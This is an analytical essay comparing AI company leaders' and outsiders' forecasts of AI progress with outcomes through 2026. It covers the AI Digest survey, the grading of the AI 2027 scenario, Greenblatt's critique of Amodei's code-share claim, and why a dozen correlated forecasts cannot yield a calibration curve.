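Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the 421 responses, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

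| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld uses simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath uses extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

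The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, so a stronger model might have beaten the forecast by a wider margin. Respondents expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, but the scores rose by 47. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

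SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Cognition tested Devin, chosen after human reviewers tried to remove faulty ones. The respondents expected the best score to rise by 16 points from its starting level, but it rose by 9. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems.

The benchmark has since become much less useful. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that models had been trained on some of the problems, and that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. Training on the problems raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a seven-point miss is weak evidence about how fast coding ability improved.

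The largest miss was on annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The survey's starting figure was out of date because the OpenAI part came from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point, still far below the result.

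Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey and made similar errors. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimating revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. She noted that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

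### AI 2027 at 65 percent of its predicted pace

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but the group wrote the scenario as outsiders. Early in 2026, they graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

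OpenAI's valuation shows how such a pace is calculated. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise therefore took about six months instead of two or three, and the group put the pace at 44%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, said the average for valuation and revenue was 80%, which implies about 116% for revenue alone.

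The group then averaged across categories such as revenue, computing power and benchmark scores, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. The 15 individual predictions had a higher mean (75%) and median (84%). The group preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than direct measures of capability.

A pace of 65% gives a stretch factor of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5, so a development that the scenario placed ten months ahead would take about 15 months. The more favorable averages give a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. All of these factors are below the minimum of 2.3 for Amodei's 90% forecast at Anthropic, but a scenario's average over many quantities isn't directly comparable to a single forecast with one date.

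*AI 2027* was never its authors' median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. If that was right, there was about a four in five chance that progress would be slower. Amodei's "I think we'll be there" implied that he thought his own forecast was more likely than not to come true.

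Two of the scenario's least accurate predictions were about coding and research. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. Uplift, the speedup that AI gives to AI research, rose at only 17% of the predicted pace.

That 17% sounds worse than it is, as Kokotajlo explained in the Second Thoughts discussion. When the group wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, and the scenario's starting value for uplift was too high. In an invented example, the scenario's uplift starts at 1.20 and rises by 0.02 a month, while real uplift starts at 1.03 and rises at the same rate. After ten months, real uplift is 1.23, which the scenario reached after six weeks. Progress is therefore scored at 15% of the predicted pace,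 even though uplift grew as fast as predicted.

Uplift is also hard to measure. In mid-2026 Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.3 to 2.9 for Anthropic's researchers, depending on how the calculation combined coding with other work and whether AI helped more with low-stakes code. These figures do not include any correction for wordy code.

### How the AI 2027 group revised its forecasts

AI Futures Project first moved its forecast dates later, then moved them earlier three times in a year. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

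AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave forecasts for when there would be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their dates earlier mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed.

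In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead again moved their forecasts slightly earlier and raised their estimate of the pace relative to AI 2027 from 65% to 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the rise comes from a change in method, because they removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

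METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason. It implied that AI had raised the company's pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November a probability under 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast would be penalized more than 4.6 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for Amodei's missed forecast at an assumed 65%. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3 times. But the group estimates that AI's effect on the pace of research is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in February uplift had been one of the scenario's worst results.

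### Taylor's yearly collection

The 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded are a poor guide to how insiders differ from outsiders, because most of the overconfidence came from outsiders. Only two of the predictions clearly came from people then running companies that build leading AI models, Amodei and Elon Musk. Eight of the other ten were also wrong. One user of the social network X expected an AI to score 75% on a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was 37.2%. Another expected the Chinese agent Manus to improve enough in six months to replace half of all white-collar jobs.

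One of the eight was too pessimistic. In 2023 Taylor considered a puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with exact numbers of double and triple repetitions. Taylor predicted that AI might learn to solve it but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later graded the prediction as false, having underestimated language models, especially "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

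The one fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed difficult tasks for AI, and Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor thought that AI could perhaps do one. The forecast specified a count and a date, but one success is little evidence of skill. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics that almost nobody else foresaw. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November.

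### Insiders and outsiders on the same developments

Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Interpreting their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

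No published survey put the same questions to company leaders and outsiders, but some of their forecasts covered similar ground.

| Development | Insiders | Outsiders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of merged code at Anthropic | Amodei: within six months | Greenblatt: not within six months | Probably about 50% after seven months; over 80% after 14 |
| Length of software tasks AI can do | Schrittwieser: eight hours at 50% success by mid-2026 | Most forecasters: three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Eight hours by February 2026; three hours by April |
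| AI solves major open problems | OpenAI: "more significant discoveries" from 2028 | AI researchers' median: a famous mathematics problem around 2054 | October and November 2026 |

Outsiders did better on the first row, the only one about how much of a company's work AI would do. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on task length, and much slower progress on open problems, where the outsiders' error was very large. Those outsiders were more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, surveyed in December 2024. They expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take almost 30 years, but it took under two, a stretch factor below 0.1. Some of them presumably worked at AI companies, so the two groups are not fully separate.

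Todd's rule for company leaders amounts to a stretch factor of between 1 and 3. Amodei's forecast fits if it was about Anthropic. If it was about the whole industry, it remains unfulfilled after almost 21 months, so its stretch factor is already about 3.5 and rising. The rule would also have been wrong for Schrittwieser, whose forecast came true in about half the time he allowed. The rule is a reasonable discount for leaders' claims about their own company's work, but claims about other companies' work need a larger discount.

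Todd's forecasts mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, although readers had accused Todd of believing industry hype in 2025. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score passed that a year early and reached 94% by September. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and had often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

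In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence (2026) records that by early March this already looked "clearly too conservative". Cotra had also predicted that AI probably wouldn't publish a paper in a top mathematics or computer science journal in 2026. Within months Cotra thought that forecast was wrong too, though on reflection the case was more ambiguous.

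### Possible reasons for the insiders' record

Insiders can see models months before the public does, so their forecasts should be better, at least in the short run. There is some evidence that they knew something outsiders didn't. In April 2026, AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respected still said, in private as well as in public, that they expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave this only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed. By November its forecast had moved much closer to theirs, because METR had seen internal data that outsiders normally can't.

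Private knowledge doesn't explain which insiders did well. Schrittwieser made the most accurate dated forecast about software agents by extending METR's public chart. OpenAI had unreleased models and still expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Amodei was wrong about his own company's code a few months ahead, a forecast on which he should have had the greatest advantage.

Expertise may matter less in short-run forecasting than it seems to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a large tournament on existential risks, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on short-run questions in the specialists' own fields. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. The tournament covered more than AI, and its specialists lacked a chief executive's access.

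Commercial incentive is the obvious alternative explanation. A company that sells coding tools benefits when customers and investors believe that AI will soon write most code, and this probably influences which forecasts its executives make in public. The incentive fits the forecasts about code share and autonomous engineers, but not OpenAI's low forecast about discoveries, since a bolder one would have been better advertising. It also can't explain why AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, or why so many of the outsiders on Taylor's list were too optimistic.

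Much of the pattern makes sense if insiders pay more attention to what AI can do than to how many people will use it. Schrittwieser's forecast and OpenAI's forecast about discoveries were about what the best model could do, so a single model was enough to make each true. Both came true on time or early, with Schrittwieser's judged at the 50% success rate he had in mind. Garman's forecast was about most developers, and Amodei's, on its natural reading, was about the whole industry. Those forecasts couldn't come true until typical workplaces changed, and both missed.

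People inside a company also judge by the work around them, and an executive at an AI company works somewhere much further ahead than most. Two programmers who replied to Redwood Research's assessment likewise judged Anthropic's share of AI-written code by their own experience. One used Claude Code for more than 90% of their code and so found Amodei's number easy to believe, although Claude did something interesting on its own only perhaps 10% of the time. The other, with more than 20 years' experience and poor results from AI tools, thought even 50% at Anthropic was far too high.

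This explanation is consistent with fast revenue growth, because a minority of heavy users can produce that growth while most firms change slowly. Customers adopted AI faster than almost anyone predicted in the same year that forecasts about "most developers" failed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had $100 billion by July. In the JetBrains survey, about 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code, but the average was only 47%.

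### Official documents and self-assessment

Written company statements about current AI use have been more reliable than interviews. In January 2026, Anthropic's spokesperson put the share of code written by AI at 70–90%, while Cherny claimed "pretty much 100%". The company's later report was closer to the spokesperson's range. A company has to settle on a definition before it can publish a number, and several people usually check the number.

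Review doesn't make official forecasts more accurate the way it does official statistics, because colleagues can check a figure for last month but not one for next year. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date for human-level AI when it discussed Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. That forecast, made in a formal submission to the White House, was bolder than what Amodei said aloud in the same month. OpenAI's official forecast on discoveries was far too cautious.

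Insiders have also judged their own forecasts. OpenAI declared its research intern finished. Amodei said that within Anthropic his 90% forecast was "absolutely true", though the company's chatbot had earlier given the forecast an F when The Information asked.

Outsiders also graded themselves, often harshly. The AI 2027 group chose 65% over the more flattering averages, Taylor recorded a personal failure, and Cotra admitted to having "completely bombed" on revenue. They had written down numbers in advance, which left less room for argument. They also had less to lose, since a wrong forecast was unlikely to drive away customers or investors. The insiders' self-assessment helps explain why people still argue about whether some of their predictions were wrong, though it can't have caused the errors, which came first.

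### Greenblatt's argument on trust

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, concluded from the 90% forecast that the public shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even on simple questions, unless something more official and precise supports them. Amodei had been wrong about a simple fact, the share of his own company's code that AI was writing at the time. He had two incentives to overstate it, since a high share made his forecast look right and AI progress look fast.

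The argument matters because Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that it can reduce the risk of a catastrophe by warning governments and the public about what its models can do. Those warnings can work only if people believe the company. Greenblatt feared that Anthropic would also be slow to admit an error about powerful AI arriving by early 2027. He alleged that the company more generally leaves misconceptions uncorrected when they suit its leaders, although he did not document the examples he gave.

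Someone who ignored company leaders and followed the superforecasters would have been badly surprised by 2026, while someone who took the leaders' dates and allowed up to three times as long would have done fairly well. Greenblatt's forecasts illustrate the risk of distrusting the leaders. He was right about the 90%, but Taylor also recorded that he expected models to reach a 50% time horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. Models can already do tasks that take a person about a week, and if their time horizon keeps doubling at the recent rate, it will reach two weeks by early 2027, about a year ahead of his date.

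Outsiders have also moved towards Anthropic's view of powerful AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That is still later than Anthropic's forecast. One group's changed expectations do not show that Anthropic's forecast is correct, but it looks much less extreme than it did when Greenblatt was writing.

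This reply defends the leaders' forecasts, but Greenblatt mainly objected to a claim about the present. A stretch factor can't excuse what Amodei said that October about the code at Anthropic, because he could have asked someone for the figure. Greenblatt did allow that someone who read the whole exchange carefully, including the words "on many teams", could have come away with roughly the right idea. It makes sense to treat insiders' dates as useful but early, especially for changes in how people work, and to ask insiders for definitions and documents when they describe their own companies.

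Greenblatt also worried that criticism like his would discourage executives from making predictions. He promised to make a point of praising leaders who made meaningful short-term predictions, and he asked Anthropic for more forecasts covering the next 3 to 12 months, with clear resolution criteria.

### What research on other executives adds

Executives in other industries are also too sure of themselves. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns they had collected from American financial executives over about ten years. Each executive gave a range that was supposed to have an 80% chance of containing the return, but only 36% of the returns fell within the ranges. Executives whose ranges for the market were too narrow also tended to be too certain about their own firms.

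The researchers measured how narrow the executives' ranges were, not how optimistic they were. A person whose ranges are too narrow will be surprised in both directions. This fits the AI insiders better than pure optimism does, since Amodei's predicted date for code was too early and OpenAI's for discoveries was too late. "Three to six months" was a very narrow range for a change as large as the one Amodei described. A finance chief gains nothing by telling a researcher that the stock market is predictable, so the finding also shows that executives can be overconfident without a sales motive.

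The 36% figure itself doesn't apply to AI. Financial executives have no inside information about the whole stock market and can't influence it, while Amodei could see Anthropic's code and encourage his staff to use Claude. Ben-David and co-authors also asked for a range every time, whereas AI executives choose when to make forecasts and rarely give ranges. Executives aren't the only forecasters whose ranges are too narrow. Only three of Todd's five formal forecasts have stayed within the ranges Todd gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

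### Why there is no calibration curve

A calibration curve groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group happened. The insider forecasts from this period can't support one because there are only about a dozen and almost none came with a probability. If a scorer fills in the missing probabilities, such as 65% for one forecast and 80% for another, the curve will partly measure the scorer's guesses.

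Even with stated probabilities, a dozen forecasts would be too few to detect overconfidence reliably. Suppose an executive makes 12 unrelated forecasts at 70% confidence. A well-calibrated executive would get five or fewer right only about 4% of the time, so a scorer might treat five or fewer as a sign of overconfidence. But an executive who was right only half the time would still get six or more right 61% of the time, and so would usually escape detection.

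The forecasts are also closely related. Many depended on how good coding agents became, so one generation of models could make several of them come true together. If n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ between their outcomes, they carry about as much information about the hit rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 12 forecasts with a correlation of 0.3, that is 12 / 4.3, or about 2.8. Amodei's two forecasts from March 2025 and his later one at Davos are all largely about how fast AI takes over software work, so they are nowhere near three separate tests.

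Public scorecards also have too few settled predictions to give a precise success rate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of well-known predictions, had settled five by September and marked one as correct. Even if the five were independent and fairly chosen, the true success rate could be from below 1% to about 72%.

Having many forecasters doesn't make up for having few questions. AI Digest also asked its respondents whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. For the three areas that could be scored, the median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, and Epoch AI reports that all three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But all 421 people were forecasting the same three events, which are too few to conclude that they did no better than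 chance.

A dozen forecasts are too few to establish how often an insider who says "probably" is right, but they can show how early or late each event was and whether the errors follow a pattern. They show that insiders don't always promise too much, since OpenAI's forecast on discoveries was far too low. They also show that whether a forecast covers one company or the whole industry can matter more than the probability chosen.

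Answering that would take many more forecasts of the kind Greenblatt requested. With 100 independent forecasts at 70% confidence, a calibrated forecaster would usually get between 61 and 79 right, and one who was right half the time would usually fall below that range. A company that published ten a quarter would have 100 after two and a half years, though the questions couldn't all depend on the same model.
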